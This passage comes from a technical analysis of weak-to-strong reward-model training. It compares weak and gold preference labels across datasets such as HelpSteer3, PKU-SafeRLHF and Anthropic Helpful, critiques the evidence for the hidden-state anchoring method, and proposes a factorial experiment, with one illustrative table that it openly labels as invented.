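| UltraFeedback → Anthropic Helpful | 8.0 | 1.9 | −1.9 | 8.3 | −0.5 | −2.2 |
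| Anthropic Harmless → PKU | −3.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −5.2 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic Harmless → RAIL | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| PKU → Anthropic Harmless | 7.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 8.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| PKU → RAIL | 9.9 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 10.5 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| RAIL → Anthropic Harmless | 2.3 | −0.8 | −1.0 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| RAIL → PKU | −7.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −7.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The harm from weak labels varies far more than its average suggests. In 9 of the 24 combinations, weak labels help. The four combinations with HelpSteer3 as the source account for more than half of the total harm. HelpSteer3 has only 8,854 pairs for training the student, compared with 57,698 in Anthropic Helpful, so scarce data may make weak labels more harmful. But RAIL has even fewer pairs, 3,931, and weak labels do little harm there.

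If the 24 combinations were independent, the average drop in accuracy and anchoring's average gain of 0.92 points would each have a standard error of about 0.45 points. The combinations share datasets and models, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The reported variation between seeds is hard to rely on, because two values, 0.72 and 0.77, make up 23 of the 54 standard deviations for Llama on the helpfulness datasets. Some test sets are also small. HelpSteer3 has 915 test pairs, so a single accuracy measured on it has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

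All four negative gaps occur when PKU-SafeRLHF is the target, because models trained on either of the other harmlessness datasets scored higher on it than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. The score of a model trained on the target's own gold labels is therefore not a true upper bound. Excluding PKU-SafeRLHF as a target raises the average gap under gold labels from 5.22 to 7.41 points and lowers the weak labels' share from 18% to 13%.

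The gaps between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful are almost the same in both directions, at 11.7 and 11.6 points for Llama. Two conflicting standards would produce this symmetry, since a model trained on either dataset would learn a rule that the other contradicts. Between PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic Harmless, the gap is 7.7 points in one direction and −3.4 in the other, which looks more like one dataset being better training data.

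### Does drift explain the cost of weak labels?

Weak labels may harm a student by changing its representations. Le and colleagues used CKA and CCA to measure representation drift in Llama students trained on HelpSteer3, and found that anchoring generally reduced it, as intended. But all the students they compared learned from weak labels. To show that weak labels cause the drift, they would need to show that students trained on gold labels drift less.

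The probes are more informative. To make them, Le and colleagues froze these students and fitted a new linear head to each, using gold HelpSteer3 labels. The table compares the new heads with the students' original ones.

| Student | Head | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary | New | 71.1% | 55.1% | 69.3% |
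| Confidence-based | Original | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Confidence-based | New | 70.2% | 59.0% | 70.1% |
| ANCHOR | Original | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| ANCHOR | New | 75.2% | 60.0% | 70.3% |

On Anthropic Helpful, training a new head on gold labels raised the ordinary student's accuracy only from 54.4% to 55.1%, while a student trained on gold labels throughout scored 61.0%. If weak labels had damaged only the head, the new head should have recovered much more of the lost accuracy. This is the best evidence in the paper that weak labels made the representation worse.

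The new heads are an imprecise test of the features, though. On HelpSteer3, the ordinary student's new head scored 4.6 points below its original one despite learning from better labels, so it was probably not fitted very well. The confidence-based student had no anchoring, yet its features were nearly as good for the two targets as the anchored student's. Le and colleagues also did not probe the pretrained model without further training, so ordinary training may have either destroyed usable information or just improved the features less than anchoring did.

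### Is it anchoring or just restraint?

Any method that keeps a model from changing much might work as well as anchoring. Le and colleagues tested several such methods on Llama, with HelpSteer3 as the source dataset. The methods were stopping training when accuracy on held-out source data peaked, reducing the LoRA rank from 16 to 8, scaling the finished LoRA update to 75% of its size, and L2-SP, which penalises the squared distance between the current and pretrained weights.

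| Training | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels, ordinary | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Early stopping | 76.5% | 56.8% | 70.2% |
| LoRA rank 8 | 75.5% | 55.8% | 70.0% |
| Update scaled to 75% | 75.4% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| L2-SP, strength 0.001 | 76.3% | 58.6% | 71.2% |
| L2-SP, strength 0.0001 | 76.7% | 57.1% | 72.9% |
| L2-SP, strength 0.00001 | 76.3% | 59.1% | 71.5% |
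| ANCHOR, λ = 0.01 | 76.6% | 58.2% | 70.2% |
| ANCHOR, λ = 0.001 | 76.7% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| ANCHOR, λ = 0.0001 | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Gold labels, ordinary | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

Every kind of restraint in the table improved accuracy on both targets. Averaged over the two, the best L2-SP setting achieved about three quarters of anchoring's gain without using the hidden states. Anchoring still did best overall, so its benefit doesn't come only from making the update shorter or smaller. But the results don't show that hidden states are the only thing worth preserving.

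The weakest penalty worked best, and Le and colleagues found the same in two further settings with Qwen. They did not try a weaker one, so the best strength may be lower. Anchoring layers halfway and three quarters of the way through the network did worse than anchoring the last layer in eight of nine comparisons.

Scaling the update down further sharply reduced accuracy on HelpSteer3, to 56.8% at half the update's size and 52.0%, close to chance, at a quarter. Presumably the reward head had adapted to the fully updated hidden states and worked poorly on partly updated ones, so staying closer to the pretrained model didn't help.

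Anchoring also helped reward models choose among answers, at least in a small test. Le and colleagues had Llama reward models pick the best of four UltraFeedback answers, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Anchoring raised the success rate of models trained on HelpSteer3 from 45.2% to 48.9%. The average gain across the three helpfulness sources was 2.2 percentage points.

### Where anchoring failed

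Qwen trained on HelpSteer3 did badly on Anthropic Helpful however the researchers anchored it.

| Qwen trained on HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher (1.7 billion parameters) | 75.7% | 59.4% |
| Weak labels, ordinary | 72.7% | 59.4% |
| Weak labels, ANCHOR, λ = 0.01 | 73.3% | 54.3% |
| Weak labels, ANCHOR, λ = 0.0001 | 76.1% | 56.8% |
| Gold labels | 79.2% | 58.4% |
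| SEAM labels | 64.2% | 67.6% |

Anchoring lowered accuracy on Anthropic Helpful, and stronger anchoring lowered it more. Gold labels didn't help there either, since the 8-billion-parameter model trained on them scored a point below the small teacher. The student trained on SEAM's labels scored by far the highest of the students there, but the lowest on HelpSteer3.

SEAM kept the prompts, answers and pretrained network the same. So Qwen could learn to rank Anthropic Helpful's answers from HelpSteer3's text, but it learned something else from HelpSteer3's own labels. Either a different labelling standard or a shortcut that works only on HelpSteer3, such as a preference for long answers, would have this effect, but missing features would not.

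SEAM also comes close to the experiment in which one judge relabels every dataset. A model normally has an advantage on a dataset if it was trained on that dataset's own prompts and answers. This advantage is the 5.22 points calculated above with gold labels, but it disappeared with SEAM's labels. The students averaged 8.73 points below the gold-label models on their own source and 8.05 points below them elsewhere, so training on the same source was a disadvantage of 0.7 points. If unfamiliar prompts and answers were the main cause of the 5.22-point gap, some advantage should have remained after the labels changed.

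This is suggestive at best, and Le and colleagues do not draw the conclusion themselves. The test set kept its original labels, so learning SEAM's labels more accurately doesn't improve a student's test accuracy where the two sets of labels disagree, as they often did on HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Harmless. That can't be the whole explanation, because on RAIL the SEAM students agreed with the test labels 79–88% of the time, and the home advantage still fell from 6.4 points with gold labels to −1.3 with SEAM's. Poor labels might also make a student rely more on what it learned in pretraining, which would make the choice of source matter less.

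### The missing combination

The 5.22-point gap includes everything that gold source labels fail to fix: label mismatch, new kinds of prompt and answer, shortcuts, and any distortion that fine-tuning causes when the labels are correct. Kumar and colleagues proved that such distortion can happen. The 18% and the remaining 82% therefore can't be read as the shares due to labels and representations, respectively.

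Le and colleagues make a more modest claim. They present evidence that representations fail under weak labels, and they attribute much of the gap that remains after anchoring to the difficulty of transfer between datasets, which persists with gold labels. In their results, anchoring cuts the performance drop from weak labels from 1.15 to 0.23 points. That would mean the two causes interact, with weak labels reducing performance mostly by degrading the representation.

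But the 0.23 is the difference between the gap of weak-label students trained with anchoring (5.45) and that of gold-label students trained without it (5.22). The weak-label students should be compared with gold-label students that were also anchored, whose gap Le and colleagues don't report. We call this unknown gap g.

| | No anchoring | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 5.22 | g |
| Weak labels | 6.37 | 5.45 |

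If anchoring does nothing for a student with gold labels, g is 5.22 and weak labels make an anchored student 0.23 points worse, so the interaction is as Le and colleagues' figures suggest. If anchoring helps gold-label students by the same 0.92 points as weak-label ones, g is 4.30. Weak labels then make a student 1.15 points worse with or without anchoring, so there is no interaction, and anchoring helps reward models regardless of label quality.

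Some of the results suggest a value below 5.22. Anchored students with weak labels beat unanchored students with gold labels on 11 of the 24 targets. If anchoring only undid the damage from weak labels, the anchored students would at most match the unanchored ones. However, chance and the smoothing effect of a teacher's labels could explain some of these wins.

GRM offers a better clue, because it beat ordinary training on both the source and the targets when Yang and colleagues trained it on the original labels. Preserving hidden states can therefore help a good deal when the labels are unaltered. GRM also made the models less dependent on the amount of training data. When Yang and colleagues cut the training set from 400,000 pairs to 40,000, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model lost 8.1 points on RewardBench, while GRM with a linear head lost 1.2. GRM's penalty works differently from ANCHOR's,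 so we can't simply use these gains to fill the empty cell in the table.

Yang and colleagues' test with flipped labels covered all four combinations of clean or flipped labels and ordinary or protected hidden states. GRM's resistance to the flips is the pattern we would expect if the two causes interact. But the test measured the quality of optimised answers rather than accuracy on another dataset, and its label errors were random, unlike those of a weak teacher.

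### Weak teachers on unfamiliar data

In Le and colleagues' experiments, the teacher labels data from the same dataset it was trained on, and the shift comes only when the student is tested. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, introduced the shift earlier. Their teachers label data unlike their training data, as a radiologist might when reading scans from an unfamiliar machine.

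The RAVEN paper describes an experiment in which a weak image classifier, trained on ordinary photographs, labeled photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, a stronger model trained on these labels did worse than the weak classifier. RAVEN, the paper's proposed remedy, trains a linear classifier on a frozen network. The stronger models that failed were probably trained the same way. If so, their representations did not drift, and the labels caused the whole failure through their effect on the final layer.

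RAVEN uses several teachers and learns how much weight to give each. It first trains the student on examples where all the teachers agree, then alternates between adjusting the teachers' weights and updating the student. By the end, it usually gave the most weight to the teacher that was best on the new data, without using any correct labels. Jeon and colleagues also tested it on preference data, using 0.5-billion-parameter teachers that had learned from Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and then labelled its harmlessness pairs. GPT-4o judged the answers of the resulting policies, and RAVEN improved on the best alternative by 33%.

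Weak labels would probably cause a drop of far more than 1.15 points in this arrangement. Le and colleagues' Llama teacher scored 74.0% on HelpSteer3, where it was trained, but only 53.0% on Anthropic Helpful. A student trained on its labels for Anthropic Helpful would therefore be learning from nearly random labels. The share of a transfer failure due to labels depends on how accurate the labeller is on the particular data it labels, as well as on how good it is in general.

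Labels and representations can also interact without any drift. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses linear models on fixed features. The inputs fall into a majority group and a minority group, such as cows on grass and cows in a desert. The features that determine the right answer are the same in both groups, but the teacher's representation mixes them with the background more than the student's does.

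When the teacher and student train on data with the same share of minority examples, the student always outperforms the teacher, given enough labelled data. When the shares differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it may not outperform the teacher even with unlimited data. More data averages out the teacher's random errors, but not the errors it makes because it learned from a different mix. How much of the teacher's error the student inherits depends on how well the student's features separate the object from the background, even though training never changes those features. An interaction between labels and representations therefore doesn't prove that bad labels degraded the representation.

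### A full factorial design

A factorial experiment runs every combination of its treatments, so researchers can measure the effect of each with and without the others. This experiment would vary whether the labels are gold or weak, whether anchoring is used, and whether the labels follow each dataset's original standard or one judge's standard across all the training and test pairs. To produce weak labels under the judge's standard, a weak teacher would first learn from the judge's labels.

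The gaps below are invented to show how to read the results. Each gap is the average difference, in accuracy points, between a model and an unanchored model trained on the target's gold labels under the same standard.

| Labels | Anchoring | Original standards | Common standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | No | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Gold | Yes | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Weak | No | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Weak | Yes | 4.8 | 1.8 |

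A main effect is the average change from one treatment across all settings of the others. In this example, a common standard reduces the gap by 3.0 points in every row, so its main effect is 3.0 and it doesn't interact with the other treatments. Label mismatch would be the largest cause. Weak labels add 1.4 points to the gap without anchoring and 0.4 with it, for a main effect of 0.9. Anchoring reduces the gap by 0.6 points with gold labels and 1.6 with weak ones, for a main effect of 1.1.

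The interaction between weak labels and anchoring is 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0 point, which is the damage that anchoring prevents only when the labels are weak. The 0.6 points that it prevents with gold labels would come from distortion that happens even with good labels, or from regularisation in general. Adding an L2-SP treatment would help separate distortion from the general effect of regularisation. The 1.4 points that remain with gold labels, anchoring and a common standard would come from new prompts and answers, shortcuts, missing features, or drift that anchoring failed to prevent.

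When the two causes interact, the share of the gap due to labels depends on which cause is addressed first. In the worst case, the gap is 6.4 points. Switching to gold labels first reduces it by 1.4 points, and anchoring then reduces it by another 0.6. Anchoring first reduces it by 1.6 points, and gold labels then reduce it by only 0.4. The total reduction is 2.0 points in either order, but the labels' share of the original gap is 22% when they are switched first and 6% when they are switched second.

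Interactions are also harder to measure than main effects. An interaction combines four averages, so its standard error is twice that of any one of them if their errors are independent. Le and colleagues' results vary so much between datasets that a 1-point difference would be hard to establish with six datasets. The experiment should therefore use more. It should also use teachers of several strengths, to measure how the damage grows as labels get worse.

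The most useful addition would be to train anchored students with gold labels. This would require only 36 training runs, one for each combination of six datasets, two model families and three seeds. Le and colleagues have already trained five times as many strong models.
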